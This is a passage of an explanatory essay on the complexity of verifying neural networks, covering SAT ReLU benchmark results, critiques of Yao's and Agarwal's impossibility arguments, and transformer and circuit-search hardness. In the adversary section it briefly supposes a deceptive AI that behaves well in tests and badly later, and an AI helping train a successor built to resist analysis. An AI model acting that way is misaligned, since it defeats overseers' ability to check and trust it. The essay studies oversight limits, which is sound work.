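The theorem also assumes that P does not equal NP, which appears to be still unproved in December 2026. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but two other standard hardness assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026. One was that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n^2 steps. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n^3 steps. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published methods for these problems with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995, based on a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced.

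These improvements are tiny. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 percent smaller than n^2. The result doesn't suggest that P = NP, because both problems were already in P, but it does show that a limit on oversight is no more certain than the assumption it depends on.

### A benchmark made of formulas

The verification competition's SAT ReLU benchmark consists entirely of translated formulas. According to Ladner and colleagues, it contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses gives a network with 700 hidden neurons, more than twice as many as ACAS Xu. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed the benchmark because the right answers are known in advance, which makes it useful for catching bugs.

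Four tools answered all 100 questions correctly. The table shows some of the 2026 results:

| Tool | Counterexamples found (of 50) | Proofs completed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright (each) | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 39 |
| ACT | 50 | 1 |
| NNV and n2v (each) | 50 | 0 |

The lower rows fit the difference between NP and coNP. One correctly guessed input is enough to show that a counterexample exists, but no single input can prove that there are none.

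Trying all 2^100 assignments of a 100-variable formula at a billion per second would take nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The competition's rules limit the total time allowed for all instances in a benchmark to six hours.

Despite this success, the tools may not be able to handle every formula of this size. Manino and colleagues generated the formulas for a similar set of 96 networks. To make an unsatisfiable formula, they started with the contradiction "x1 and not x1", then repeatedly picked a clause c and a variable x and replaced c with the two clauses "c or x" and "c or not x".

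Each replacement adds one clause, and a single step reverses it, because the two new clauses together imply c. So an unsatisfiable 500-clause formula built this way has a proof of only 498 steps. If Manino made the competition's formulas the same way, every true specification in the benchmark has a short proof. Formulas without short proofs could be much harder.

The choice of tool also matters. Manino and colleagues converted their 96 networks into C code and included them in a collection of 912 verification problems. They then ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on the collection. These tools analyse the code itself, including its rounding errors. On average, they answered 11 percent of the problems correctly and 3 percent incorrectly. Unlike specialised network verifiers, they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

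### From coNP to the age of the universe

Yao's *The Alignment Trap* gives its own proof that checking safety is coNP-complete. For any given formula, Yao imagines a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The system is perfectly safe exactly when every assignment makes the formula true, and checking that is a standard coNP-complete problem. This result agrees with those for ReLU networks.

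In the paper's summary, Yao says that checking a powerful AI "could exceed the age of the universe", which is possible. Yao later says that coNP-completeness proves that nobody could finish verifying a complex AI in the universe's lifetime, which doesn't follow. By the same reasoning, nobody could have solved the larger SAT ReLU instances, and routine work in chip design would be impossible, since deciding whether two circuits always give the same output is also coNP-complete.

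Yao also applies the theorem to systems that may fail occasionally. If a formula with m variables is false for only one assignment, the corresponding system fails on one input in 2^m. The proof therefore shows that checking is hard for any permitted failure rate below 2^−m. Yao claims that a permitted failure rate of 10^−9, typical of high-stakes engineering, is low enough to make checking hard for any sufficiently complex system.

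This has the relationship backwards, because 2^−m shrinks as the system gets more complex. A limit of 10^−9 is below 2^−m only when m is 29 or less. A 29-bit input has about 540 million possible values, and a computer testing a billion per second could try them all in under a second. For longer inputs, the proof does not cover a limit of 10^−9, which enough representative tests could support.

### Does an adversary make the worst case matter?

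Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results often matter little in practice. Quicksort, for example, can take on the order of n^2 steps to sort n items but is usually much faster. Yao replies that a highly capable AI searches for edge cases and exploits them, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". A deceptive system might also behave well in tests and badly later.

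The reply rests on a confusion between two kinds of worst case. An AI or human attacker who searches for edge cases wants the worst input to one network. A proof that the specification holds for every input covers that input, however skilled the attacker is. The hardness theorem concerns the worst network that anyone could give to a verifier. Searching for bad inputs to a fixed network doesn't change its weights, so it doesn't make the network any harder to verify.

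Worst-case hardness matters more when an adversary can influence the weights. A malicious developer, or an AI that helps to train its successor, could build a network that resists analysis. Because someone has a reason to produce worst cases, they are no longer just rare accidents. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can find certain kinds of hidden behaviour.

An overseer can still protect itself by putting the burden of proof on the developer and deploying only networks that a sound verifier has approved. The adversary then can't get a bad network accepted, though it can still get a network rejected. This policy also rejects good networks that nobody can verify, and it would currently reject every large language model under any broad safety specification.

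### Why Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed network

Some writers appeal to a stronger result, Rice's theorem of 1953. Under this theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever print the word "attack". Suppose one could. Take any program that prints nothing, and add an instruction at the end to print "attack". The new program prints the word exactly when the original one stops, so the checker could tell whether any such program stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

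Agarwal uses Rice's theorem to argue that alignment is undecidable for transformers that can carry out any computation. The theorem relies on programs that may run forever or use unlimited memory, but a network with a fixed size, limited numerical precision and a fixed context window (the longest text it can read at once) always finishes a single run and has finitely many possible inputs. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens, so it has about 10^4,814 possible full-length prompts. A program that tried them all would eventually answer any question about the model's response to each one.

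That program would be useless in practice, but its existence means that the question is decidable, so the obstacle is the time needed to decide it. Agarwal accepts this and says that NP-hardness is the relevant result for deployed models with fixed context and precision.

Rice's theorem could apply to an idealised AI agent that writes notes to an unlimited store and reads them back. Even then, it would rule out only a checker that works for every such agent. The theorem also applies to computer programs in general, yet engineers proved that the seL4 kernel meets its specification.

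### Transformers and circuits

Verification can be even harder for transformers than for ReLU networks. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), by Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, studies encoders, which read a text and can accept or reject it. The problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. This is undecidable for some idealised encoders with unlimited precision. With fixed-width numbers it is decidable, but in some cases it is still hard for NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. The paper does not cover encoder-decoder models, which are more expressive and for which almost all questions of this kind are undecidable.

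Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin proved that verifying properties of the transformers they studied is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. No polynomial-time method can solve every case of it, and unlike the result for ReLU networks, this conclusion does not depend on an unproved assumption.

The extra difficulty of verifying transformers comes from allowing extremely long texts. The shortest counterexample may be far longer than the description of the transformer, so nobody could check it quickly. If the context window is short enough to fill, a counterexample is a prompt that anyone can check by running the model. With fixed-width numbers, deciding whether a counterexample exists is then in NP. The problem is still hard in the worst case, but no harder than verifying ReLU networks.

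Adolfi and colleagues studied the search for circuits that explain a model's behaviour. They proved that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case, including some that require only an approximate answer. They also found that a computer can efficiently answer some more modest questions about circuits.

As with verification, these results don't show that the search is hard in a particular trained network. They also matter less to a researcher who doesn't need the smallest circuit. A network with 100 components has 2^100 possible circuits, but removing components one at a time, as Hadad and colleagues did, takes only about 100 checks. Each check can be hard in the worst case, but the method was practical on their small image classifiers.
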